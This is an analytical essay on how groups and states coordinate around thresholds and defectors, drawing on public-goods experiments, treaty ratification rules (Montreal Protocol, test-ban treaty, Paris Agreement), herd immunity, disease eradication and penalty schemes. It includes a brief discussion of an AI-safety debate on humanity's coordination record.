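Yet the threshold itself didn't require everyone to contribute, since eight players giving 20 chips each could have supplied 160. The groups needed everyone because they split the target almost evenly among ten players, and 15 chips each was the obvious share. Some groups gave a few chips more than they needed, but none gave over 161, so none could have reached the target if a player who gave 15 had given nothing.

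A group could instead ask each player for 17 chips. If one player gave nothing, the other nine would still supply 153. The table shows how this affects the payoffs, excluding a fixed €20 that every player received.

| Plan | Each player's payoff if all comply | Payoff to one player who gives nothing | Payoff to each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 chips each | €12.50 | €2.75 | −€3.25 |
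| 17 chips each | €11.50 | €18.65 | €10.65 |

If all ten players plan to give 15 chips each, the group needs every contribution, and a player who gives nothing ends up €9.75 worse off. If they plan to give 17 each, the group can do without any one contribution, so a player gains €7.15 by giving nothing. But all ten players can see this, and if two of them give nothing, the total is 136 chips and everyone loses €15.

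Fear of being the second defector may not be enough to make a self-interested player comply. Suppose each of ten players gives either 17 chips or none. Giving nothing hurts a player only if exactly one of the other nine also gives nothing, because then his own choice causes the catastrophe. Complying is in his interest only if the chance of this is at least 48 per cent. But if the other nine decide independently and each defect with the same probability, the chance is at most 39 per cent, so he should give nothing, however reliable he thinks they are.

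Suppose a threshold plan has no margin and each player chooses between 15 chips and none. Complying is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 35 per cent chance that all nine others comply, which takes about 89 per cent confidence in each of them. This makes the plan as fragile as a weakest-link plan, and doubts can spread among the players as they did in the minimum-effort game. Adding a margin protects the group against a defector but removes the fear of catastrophe that made each player comply, so players need another reason to comply, such as a penalty for defectors.

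Real people may do better than this. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the loss gave between 152 and 161 chips, so they kept small margins even without any penalty. Those margins could cover a player who gave a few chips too few, but not one who deliberately gave nothing, so they are useful if most failures come from mistakes or bad luck.

Waiting to see whether there is a shortfall would let people pay for the margin only if they needed it, but it can also encourage free riding. In Milinski's game, players could see how the fund was growing and had several rounds to make up for anyone who stopped paying, and the free riders were counting on them to do so.

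### How much uncertainty is too much?

The value of one more chip depends on how widely the threshold could vary. If its possible values cover a range of R chips, each chip within that range lowers the risk by 1/R. Let X be the loss from catastrophe, c the price of an expensive chip and b the direct benefit that each player gets from any chip. A player in a group that is aiming for the top of the range will buy his share of expensive chips if X/R + b is at least c, or:

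R ≤ X / (c − b)

With a loss of €15, a price of €1 and a benefit of 5 cents, the limit is 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared ranges above and below this limit. Each row of the table covers ten groups.

| Threshold | What a €1 chip within the range returns to its buyer | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Result |
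|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 98% | Eight groups avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 80% | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 55% | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 46% | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 18% | None avoided it |

Groups could cope with a threshold range of ten chips but not 20, as the formula predicts. This small change had a strikingly large effect, given that the average threshold was 150 every time. The results for a threshold of 150 and for a range of 100 to 200 are identical to those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a replication. The evidence for a sharp dividing line therefore comes mainly from the three new conditions, each with ten groups.

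The figures in Barrett's 2013 article, which suggests that even slight uncertainty is ruinous, seem too pessimistic. In his example, 20 countries need to cut emissions by a total of 600 units. A country that cuts q units pays q²/2, and every unit that anyone cuts gives each country a benefit of 1. If the other countries each cut their share of 30 units, a country that cuts only 1 unit saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in benefits. It will therefore cut its full share only if catastrophe would cost it at least 420.5.

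Even when the threshold is known, the 20 countries can all want to avoid catastrophe while each has a reason to leave the work to the others. This happens when catastrophe would cause each country a loss between 50 and 420.5. Below 50, avoiding it isn't worthwhile even for the group as a whole.

Barrett calculates that if the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, the loss from catastrophe would have to reach 8,703 before countries could coordinate to rule it out. His own payoff formula gives a much lower figure. To be safe, each country must cut 30.5 units. The last unit costs a country 29.5 more than it directly gains and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, so a loss of 590 is enough to justify the cut. The lower figure fits the later experiment better, because groups there did fairly well when the range was narrow.

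The formula also implies that people can tolerate more uncertainty when more is at stake. If each player in Magdeburg had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, a range of 100 chips would have been narrow enough. Actors who expect to lose nearly everything might therefore coordinate even with a very poor idea of the threshold. But nobody has tested this with stakes that large, and larger stakes help only if the actors believe they would lose that much.

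All these players at least knew the odds. In *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold, did worse when they knew only the probability of each possible value, and did worst when they didn't know the probabilities either. Early and credible commitments helped. According to experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review, an uncertain threshold is still better than none because people contribute more when they think a threshold exists.

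### Would a warning help?

Uncertainty may shrink as a threshold gets closer. Some systems recover from small disturbances more slowly as they approach a tipping point, and scientists hope to use this as an early warning. Barrett cautions that the method can miss real thresholds and detect ones that aren't there. It also works only near the threshold, when stopping quickly may be very expensive or impossible.

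Hurlstone and colleagues tested how people respond to such a warning. Besides the ten groups that knew they needed $120, 30 groups at first knew only that the threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240. The ten of these that never learned more gave $101 on average, which left them with a 42 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The groups in Magdeburg did much worse with an unknown threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that their own game had ten rounds instead of one, which may have helped. The range also matters, because a threshold between $0 and $240 may turn out to be low, so even a modest total has a fair chance of being enough, whereas in Magdeburg the first 100 chips did not reduce the risk.

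Before the sixth round, ten other groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156. Their chance of avoiding catastrophe was 38 per cent, no better than the 42 per cent for groups without a warning. The last ten groups learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132. They gave significantly more in the second half of the game than groups without a warning, and their chance was 61 per cent. With so few groups, the improvement could be due to luck.

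Groups that received the narrow warning could have ruled out catastrophe if each player had given $22 in total instead of $20, but only two of the ten did so. Hurlstone and colleagues describe this as a failure to take precautions that would have cost only $2 more each. The trade-off between margin and incentive may explain it. In their model, self-interested players stop giving when the group's total reaches about $125, because another dollar would then cost a player more than it saves him. These groups gave $124 on average. The remaining $8 would still have saved the group as a whole more than it cost.

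In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell then tested what happens when a warning brings bad news. They recruited 750 people online to play in groups of five and gave each player 40 tokens. As before, the game lasted ten rounds, and players lost 90 per cent of what they had left if the group missed the threshold.

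When groups knew from the start that they needed 100 tokens, all 25 succeeded. When they knew that they needed 150, only 64 per cent did. A higher threshold leaves players with less to protect. A player who gives his fair share of the 100 tokens keeps 20 if the group succeeds and two if it fails, while one who gives nothing keeps four because the group falls short without him. Between these two options, giving his share leaves him with more on average if the chance that the others all give theirs is greater than one in nine. With a threshold of 150, a successful contributor keeps only ten tokens, so the chance must exceed one in three.

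Other groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then warned halfway through that it was higher. Of the groups warned that it was between 135 and 165, 28 per cent gave at least 150 tokens, compared with 36 per cent of those warned that it was between 145 and 155. Neither figure was significantly better than the 28 per cent among groups told from the start only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. The more precise warning did raise contributions. Every group that received it gave at least 100 tokens, compared with 80 per cent of groups that started with the same range of 50 to 150 but were never warned.

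The lost time can leave the group needing every player to contribute. At the start, four players could supply 160 tokens, so a group that needs 150 can succeed even if the fifth gives nothing. Suppose the group has only 60 tokens when the warning comes, which is about what the model predicts for a cooperative group. Each player can give at most 20 more in the remaining five rounds, so all five can bring the total to 160, but four can bring it only to 140.

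Governments can also agree on a threshold without waiting for scientists to find one. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, they set a limit of 2°C of warming and attributed it to science, but a year later they were discussing 1.5°C. Barrett and Dannenberg judged in 2012 that the cuts countries had pledged virtually guaranteed that they would miss the 2°C target. An agreed limit deters countries only if something bad reliably happens to those that cross it. Barrett suggests using incentives that don't depend on where the threshold is, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

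## How much participation have real schemes needed?

The experiments had one threshold, the effort needed to avert the loss, but a real treaty has two. Negotiators decide how many states must ratify it before it takes legal effect. Physics or biology determines how many must change their behavior before the danger shrinks, and the two numbers can differ greatly.

| Treaty | Needed to enter into force | Time taken |
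|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states | 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption | 15 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All of 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 55 parties with 55 per cent of world emissions | Under 11 months |

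Nuclear tests have almost stopped, even though the test-ban treaty has the strictest rule for taking effect and is not yet in force. The Paris Agreement took effect fastest, but the world emits more greenhouse gas now than when countries adopted it.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons were once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. They rise slowly to the ozone layer, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol's rule for entry into force, weights each state by its consumption in 1986. A regional body such as the European Economic Community doesn't count as an extra ratification alongside its members.

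The required share of consumption was harder to reach than the required number of states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals*, 15 countries had ratified by mid-December 1988, four more than the rule required, but they accounted for less than the required two-thirds of consumption. Eight European countries and the Community then ratified together. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) records that by the end of the month 29 countries and the Community had ratified, with 83 per cent of consumption. Part of the consumption total was estimated. Seventy countries and the Community had reported their consumption, and UNEP estimated the rest, treating its figures as correct unless a government objected.

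Ozone loss is additive, so a treaty whose members accounted for 83 per cent of world consumption was a good start. The original terms required members to cut consumption to half its 1986 level by 1998. If they did so and consumption elsewhere stayed the same, world consumption would fall by 41.5 per cent. If consumption elsewhere instead grew by 10 per cent a year for ten years, it would rise from 17 to 44 per cent of the 1986 world total, and world consumption would fall by only 14 per cent. The treaty could start before China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, but it could hardly have saved the ozone layer if they had stayed out.

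The treaty's terms were also too weak. In early 1989, UNEP was already warning that the controls might not stabilize the ozone layer, and many scientists wanted a complete ban. Members later agreed to ban CFCs completely. Every state eventually joined, partly because the treaty restricted trade with non-members, as the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* explains.

### Who was making CFC-11?

All production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, should have ended by 2010. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking it, but less each year. Monitoring stations at remote sites recorded the concentration in the air falling by 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which suggested a source in the north.

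Scientists reported the unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions in 2018. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) gives average emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, about 13,000 tonnes more than the average for 2002 to 2012.

Remote stations can measure total global emissions but can't show where the emissions come from. To find the source, researchers used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which catch polluted air from the mainland, and simulated how the weather had carried each plume (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rise probably came from new, unreported production, according to a research summary from Nature Asia. Journalists and campaigners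 had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. Chinese authorities then closed some illegal factories, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019, back to their 2008 to 2012 level. Eastern China accounts for roughly 60 per cent of both the rise and the fall, and nobody has firmly located the rest. The margins of error are wide (40 percentage points either way for the rise).

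The damage was small. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2019 the unreported production added 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes of emissions, depending on how much old foam would have leaked anyway. They also calculate that each million tonnes delays the recovery of the world's ozone by about three years:

delay in years = 3 × extra emissions in millions of tonnes

The violation's estimated delay to ozone recovery is 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years for the Antarctic ozone hole. Had it continued at the same average rate for another 30 years, it would have added one to five years to the global delay. Under an additive rule, how long a defector continues matters as much as whether it defects, and in this case other countries had time to notice and respond.

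Geographical luck also helped, because few regions have stations downwind that can trace emissions to their source. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) says the gaps in monitoring are too large to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have ceased. It lists several other banned chemicals whose emissions nobody has fully explained.

Emissions that the treaty permits may do more harm than this violation did. The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, find that more escapes than negotiators assumed. These leaks can come from countries that comply fully, and if they continue at the current rate, they could delay recovery at middle latitudes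 by about seven years.

The ozone layer is nevertheless recovering. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, it should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. These dates are uncertain. Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels*, found that successive assessments between 2006 and 2022 pushed back a related milestone by 17 years, far longer than the delay caused by illegal CFC-11.

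### A test ban that isn't in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear test explosions. It can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states all took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

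A rule like this lets any one of the named states block the treaty. If each of the 44 had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10 per cent (0.95⁴⁴). Requiring any 40 of them would have raised it to 93 per cent. Some nuclear powers insisted on the full list because they didn't want to give up testing while a rival remained free to test. India, one of the states they had in mind, objected to the rule and refused to sign. Nine of the 44 are missing, so a threshold of 40 wouldn't have been met either.

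In practice, most of what the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was meant to achieve has happened. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, about 40 a year. India and Pakistan tested in 1998. From the middle of that year to the end of 2025, North Korea is the only state known to have set off a nuclear explosion, testing six times between 2006 and 2017, although the United States has voiced suspicions about very small Russian and Chinese tests that detectors might miss.

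It is harder to say how much credit the treaty deserves. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before negotiators finished the text. Countries that have tested hundreds of times also have less to learn from another explosion, and can do much of the work on computers. But the treaty gave states a norm to point to and a monitoring network of more than 300 stations, which is already operating and detected all six North Korean tests. States can't use the treaty to send inspectors to a suspicious site until it enters into force.

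Restraint on nuclear testing could unravel by imitation, as in Granovetter's model of riots. Pakistan first tested 17 days after India did in May 1998. Russia says it will not test unless the United States does, and in October 2025 President Trump called for American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. North Korea's tests did not lead other countries to test. A defector seems less likely to prompt others to follow if the major powers don't regard it as a model or an equal.

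### Living with nuclear holdouts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids the other members to acquire them. Two of the five, France and China, joined only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

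Still, nine nuclear-armed states is far fewer than people once expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15, 20 or 25 by the 1970s. One crude measure of the danger is the number of pairs of nuclear-armed states that could fight each other. With n such states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five states, 36 for nine and 300 for 25. Most pairs aren't enemies, so the danger won't grow in exact proportion. But the calculation shows why a regime with four holdouts can be well worth having, since each new nuclear state adds to the danger and other states' restraint still limits it.

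Limiting the number of nuclear-armed states can therefore tolerate some failure. Preventing nuclear war among the nine that have the weapons is closer to a weakest-link problem, because any of them could start one. The treaty reduces the number of states that have to hold back but does little to restrain those nine.

### How many people must be immune?

Vaccination has a threshold that anyone can derive. Let R₀ be the number of people that one infected person infects, on average, when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix evenly, a share v of those infections can't happen, and each case infects only R₀ × (1 − v) others. An outbreak dies out if that number is below one:

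R₀ × (1 − v) < 1, so v > 1 − 1/R₀

This share is the herd immunity threshold. The table uses commonly quoted values of R₀.

| Disease | R₀ | Share who must be immune |
|---|---|---|
| Measles | 12 to 18 | 92 to 94% |
| Polio | 5 to 7 | 80 to 86% |
| Smallpox | 3.5 to 6 | 71 to 83% |

More people must be vaccinated than must be immune, because vaccines sometimes fail. Two doses of measles vaccine protect about 97 per cent of people, so coverage has to reach roughly 95 to 97 per cent. One dose protects about 93 per cent, so even if everyone took it, immunity would fall short of the 93.3 per cent immunity threshold for an R₀ of 15. In 2024, about 84 per cent of the world's children received a first dose and 76 per cent a second.

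Raising participation further above the threshold makes outbreaks smaller. If each case infects R others, and R is below one, an imported case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases on average, counting itself. That is ten cases when R is 0.9 and two when R is 0.5. A population barely above the threshold will still have outbreaks, some of them fairly long.

A disease can also spread freely in one part of a population whose average immunity is high. Suppose that a city of a million people is 96 per cent immune to measles, and R₀ is 15. If the other 40,000 people are scattered evenly, each case infects 0.6 others on average, and an imported case leads to an outbreak of 2.5 cases on average, including the first. Suppose instead that 50,000 residents belong to communities in which only 40 per cent are immune, while 99 per cent of everyone else is, so the city's average is still 96 per cent. If people mix mostly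 within their own community, each early case there infects about nine others, and nearly all of the 30,000 susceptible members could catch measles. Even if half of their contacts were with outsiders, each early case would infect more than four people inside the community.

Something like this happened in Texas in 2025. About 94 per cent of the state's kindergarten pupils had been vaccinated against measles, but in Gaines County, where many families belong to a Mennonite community with low vaccination rates, the figure was about 82 per cent. The county had more than half of the 762 cases in an outbreak that killed two children. Raising coverage in a neighbouring county from 96 to 99 per cent would have done little to prevent it. Planners relying on a threshold therefore need to know who the non-compliers spend time with, as well as how many there are.

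### Smallpox and polio

Eradicating a disease, unlike controlling it at home, follows the weakest-link rule, because it fails if any country fails. Each country needs most people to take part, but some can refuse as long as enough are immune to stop the disease spreading.

When the World Health Organization intensified its smallpox campaign in 1967, it planned to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in each affected country. This worked in some places, but in crowded countries such as India the disease kept spreading despite high reported coverage. The American doctor William Foege and his colleagues had tried an alternative in eastern Nigeria at the end of 1966. They were short of vaccine, so they looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The outbreaks stopped even though fewer than half of the region's population had received the vaccine.

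The arithmetic shows why. If teams find cases early enough to prevent a share f of the infections that would otherwise follow, the condition for ending an outbreak becomes:

R₀ × (1 − v) × (1 − f) < 1

With an R₀ of 5 and half the population immune, each case would infect 2.5 people if no teams intervened, so the teams have to prevent just over 60 per cent of these infections. Without them, more than 80 per cent of the population would have to be immune. The new method relied on competent work by a much smaller number of health workers instead of the compliance of millions of people.

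Smallpox suited this approach unusually well. It caused an obvious rash, rarely spread before the patient looked ill, and had no animal host. Vaccination could protect people even a few days after exposure. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. A year later, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory, which shows that everyone who holds the virus must still be careful after natural transmission ends.

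Polio is much harder to find. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can travel a long way before doctors see a case. In 1988, when the eradication campaign began, polio paralysed about 350,000 people a year in 125 countries. Two of the three wild types have been eradicated. The third still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the only countries that have never interrupted its spread. They recorded five cases in 2021 and 99 in 2024, and the number fell again in 2025.

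In 2003, several northern Nigerian states, most persistently Kano, suspended polio vaccination over rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. This local refusal allowed the virus to spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of polio. Africa eventually eliminated the wild virus, but a strain from Pakistan paralysed a child in Malawi in 2021. Low coverage can also lead to polio outbreaks without any wild virus, because the oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can regain its strength as it passes among unvaccinated people.

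Yet none of these failures was final. A failed year in Pakistan costs money and harms some children's health, but the campaign can try again the next year. Preventing the escape of a new pathogen is also a weakest-link problem, but one failure there may not allow a second attempt. Donors do tire of repeated failure, though, and the polio campaign planned to cut its 2026 budget by 40 per cent.

### The Paris double 55

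To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. This meant that neither a few large emitters nor many small ones could bring it into force alone. But the emissions condition was based on what members emitted when they joined, and it did not require them to cut emissions by any particular amount. Each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

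If outsiders' emissions stay the same, the global cut is roughly the members' share of emissions multiplied by their average cut. Members with 55 per cent of emissions would lower the world total by 11 per cent if they cut theirs by a fifth, and would have to cut by 91 per cent to halve it. The United States, with about 11 per cent of emissions, left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. The remaining members have roughly 87 per cent and could halve the total by cutting their emissions by 57 per cent. The American departure therefore makes the task harder but not impossible, and it matters less than how little the members have pledged to cut. According to United Nations estimates from late 2025, meeting those pledges in full would still mean about 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century.

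Participation becomes more important in the last stage of cutting emissions. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet until net emissions reach about zero, so if countries with 5 per cent of today's emissions never stopped emitting, warming would continue at about a twentieth of the present rate. Others could compensate by removing carbon dioxide from the air, so climate remains an additive problem, but removal is currently expensive.

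### Does the record show that people coordinate well?

*How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck 2020) presents two readings of nuclear history as a dialogue. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, leans towards the view that it was a mess, with many near misses and recklessly dangerous systems. His opponents reply that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war, or set one off by accident, since 1945, which is the best possible result. He says this disagreement often underlies different estimates of the risk from AI, which optimists put at 1 to 10 per cent and pessimists at 40 to 80.

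Buck concedes that in 1945 he might have given only a 30 per cent chance that nobody would use nuclear weapons again, so he would have lost a bet on the outcome. But he thinks he would have won most bets on how people would behave, such as whether somebody would build a doomsday machine. He imagines giving such reckless acts a 30 per cent chance where an optimist would give them 5 per cent.

If the optimist gave a 90 per cent chance to no further use, the peaceful outcome favours the optimist by three to one. Each reckless act that happened favours Buck by six to one. Together these seem to settle the matter for Buck, but they leave out the reckless acts that people could have committed and didn't. Each of those favours the optimist by 0.95 to 0.70, so about six of them cancel one that did happen. Nobody has a list of them, because books about nuclear history mostly describe what went wrong.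 The optimist in the dialogue similarly complains that Buck concentrates on the worst examples.

Near misses are just as hard to interpret. In 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five incoming missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If there have been ten such incidents and each had a 50 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war every time was about one in a thousand, so they probably weren't that dangerous. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding it every time was 35 per cent, so the absence of war isn't very surprising.

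The length of the record doesn't settle much either. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 44 per cent chance of going 81 years without one. If the risk were 3.6 per cent a year, that chance would still be 5 per cent, even though war would be almost certain within a century.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the absence of very bad failures suggests some filter prevents them, even if nobody knows what it is. A commenter called Vaniver suggested that the filter might be survivorship bias, since people killed in a catastrophe can't discuss it and survivors will always see a history without one. Shah answered that this bias is small for disasters that leave most people alive. No human-made disaster has killed even 10 per cent of humanity, and the Second World War, the worst he could think of, killed about 2 per cent.

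An example from Lukas Finnveden shows how much depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose people are equally likely to be competent or incompetent with dangerous technology. If they're competent, there is a 70 per cent chance that everyone survives, a 20 per cent chance that only one person in 20 does, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does. If they're incompetent, the chances are 10, 20 and 70 per cent. If everyone survives, the chance that people are competent is 87.5 per cent by an ordinary calculation.

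That is also the answer under the self-indication assumption, which says you should think you are more likely to live in a world with more people. The rival self-sampling assumption treats you as randomly chosen from the people alive to ask the question. On either hypothesis, nearly all of those people live in worlds where everyone survived, so seeing that everyone survived is weak evidence that people are competent and raises the probability only to 52 per cent.

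But if the only possible disaster is one that kills 10 per cent of people, and the chances of avoiding it are still 70 and 10 per cent, the answer is about 87 per cent under both assumptions. So Shah seems to be right that survivorship can't explain away the absence of medium-sized catastrophes. We can learn much less from the record about dangers that kill everyone or nobody, and how much less depends on an unresolved philosophical dispute.

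In another reply to *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Davidmanheim objected that Buck was ignoring decades of successful arms control. States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and limits on missiles, set up inspections, and persuaded Libya, South Africa and several former Soviet republics to give up weapons or weapons programmes. Someone who bet against any such step every year would have won often, but not always. In a separate reply, Dagon argued that people are superb at coordinating, as any well-stocked shop shows, but bad at weighing extreme risks. Vaniver thought this missed the usual problem, that a few people benefit from a dangerous act while everyone shares the harm.

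The treaties and disease campaigns bear on only part of this argument, because they mostly show people succeeding at problems where a defector causes limited harm and the others have years to respond. Buck's more worrying example is state biological weapons programmes, which he says have killed thousands of people through accidental releases despite international rules. Shah said that if Covid-19 turned out to result from a biosecurity failure, he would consider the protective filter much weaker than he does now.

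Ryan_b suggested that people are good at forming groups to coordinate, but that these groups get worse at coordinating as they age. Ryan_b's examples were cheating scandals among the staff who handle nuclear weapons and withdrawals from arms-control agreements. Three years later, Russia revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty, which fits the pattern. The Montreal Protocol hasn't fit it so far. In 2016, when the protocol was 29 years old, its members extended it to another group of gases, which barely affect ozone but warm the climate.

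## Can a plan be built to survive defectors?

The Montreal Protocol could start without China and India because two absent countries couldn't undo everything the members did. Designers can sometimes build similar tolerance for defectors into a plan that lacks it, either by giving actors better reasons to comply or by limiting the harm a defector can do. Many penalties discourage defection without limiting that harm, so they work for some plans but not others.

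### Choosing whom to depend on

In the ordinary minimum-effort game, players are stuck with the least careful member of their group. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let players choose their partners. In each round, every player picked an effort from 1 to 7 and marked the others he was willing to interact with. Two players interacted only if both agreed. A player with m partners in a group of n earned, in points:

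payoff = m/(n − 1) × (60 + 20 × lowest effort among him and his partners − 10 × own effort)

Suppose a player in a group of eight picks effort level 7, and so do all his partners except one, who picks 3. He earns 50 points. If he drops that partner, he loses a seventh of his possible income but no longer suffers from the low effort, so he earns 111 points.

The theory that Riedl and colleagues used predicted that everyone would end up at effort level 1, whether or not they could choose partners. That was roughly what happened in fixed groups of 24, where the lowest effort was 1 in every round. But when groups of 24 could choose partners, at least 98 per cent of players picked level 7 from the ninth round on, apart from a small drop at the very end. When groups of eight could choose partners, nine out of ten groups reached a lowest effort of 7 within ten rounds.

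Players achieved this by cutting people off early and then taking them back. In the groups of 24, the share of possible partnerships that formed fell from 88 per cent in the first round to 59 per cent in the third, but was at least 97 per cent from the eleventh round on. In the groups of eight, players who had made more effort than their least careful partner dropped that partner 39 per cent of the time. More than 70 per cent of the low-effort players who were cut off then tried harder. By the later rounds almost nobody was excluding anyone, so an observer might not have guessed that the threat of exclusion was keeping players cooperative.

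The players had two advantages that real actors often lack. They could see everyone's past choices, and a player they excluded could no longer hurt them. Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, removed the second advantage. In some of their teams of four, the lowest contributor got no share of what the team produced, but his contribution still counted toward the total. In others, his teammates also split his lost share. The table shows how much of their money players contributed on average.

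| What determined the team's output | No exclusion | Lowest contributor loses his share | Teammates also divide that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31% | 88% | 97% |
| Lowest contribution | 22% | 44% | 77% |

Exclusion alone worked very well when output depended on the average contribution. When output depended on the lowest contribution, the rise from 22 to 44 per cent could have been due to chance, since there were only six teams of each kind. The least generous player still determined the output that generous players received, and some generous players soon gave up. Dividing the lost share helped because it paid people for contributing more than the lowest contributor.

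A country that closes its border to travellers from a careless neighbour is trying to cut itself off from the risk, as Riedl's players did when they dropped partners. A funding agency that cuts off a careless laboratory's grants penalises it, as Croson's rules did, but leaves the laboratory's freezer as dangerous as before. If an escaped pathogen would spread everywhere, nobody can avoid the risk by cutting ties with the laboratory, so the threat of losing grants has to change its behaviour before anything goes wrong.

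### Paying to punish

Players can also fine each other. In *Efficiency and Punishment in a Coordination Game* (Le Lec, Rydval and Matthey, 2014), groups of eight played eight ordinary rounds of the minimum-effort game, and most sank to low effort. In the next eight rounds, players in 12 of the groups could pay 10 cents to take 20 cents from anyone they chose. Other groups could only send free messages of disapproval, and the rest carried on as before.

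By the final round, the lowest effort averaged 3.7 in groups with fines, 2.6 in groups with messages and about 2 in the others. About a third of the groups with fines reached the best outcome or came close, and another third improved considerably. These results are less impressive than those from choosing partners, but these groups had to recover from a bad start. The statistical evidence for the difference in lowest effort is fairly weak.

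Each fine cost money to both the player who imposed it and the player who received it, and players imposed 80 per cent of the fines in the first four rounds. Over all eight rounds, players earned no more than they had before fines were available, though they were earning more by the end. Fines like these therefore pay off later, if the group survives the early failures. They also depend on volunteers, because the players who impose them bear the cost of an improvement that everyone enjoys.

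### When does joining become the better choice?

Governments can't fine each other at will, and their most obvious response to a broken promise is to break their own. In Barrett's hypothetical six-player treaty, the remaining members punished a player who left by contributing less, which endangered them too. For the same reason, a laboratory shouldn't respond to a careless rival by unsealing its own pathogens. It makes more sense to take away something unrelated that the defector values, such as trade.

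Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that Barrett sees lessons for climate policy in the Montreal Protocol, which combined firm limits on CFCs with a ban on trade. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling CFCs to them or importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. When few countries belonged, a country lost little by staying out. As membership grew, non-members had fewer places to buy CFCs and fewer customers for their refrigerators.

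In a simple model, joining an agreement becomes worthwhile once enough other countries have joined. Suppose there are 20 countries, and trade between any two is worth 1 to each. Members of the agreement trade only with each other, and so do outsiders. Complying costs a country 4 more than it directly gains from its own compliance. The table leaves out the protection a country gets from other countries' compliance, since it gets that whether or not it complies.

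| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 19 |
| 11 | 7 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 19 | 15 | 0 |

The minimum coalition is the smallest number of members at which the next country does better by joining than by staying out. Here it is 12. In general, with n countries, a compliance cost of c and trade worth g between each pair, a country should join when the number of others who have joined, k, satisfies:

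k > (n − 1)/2 + c/(2g)

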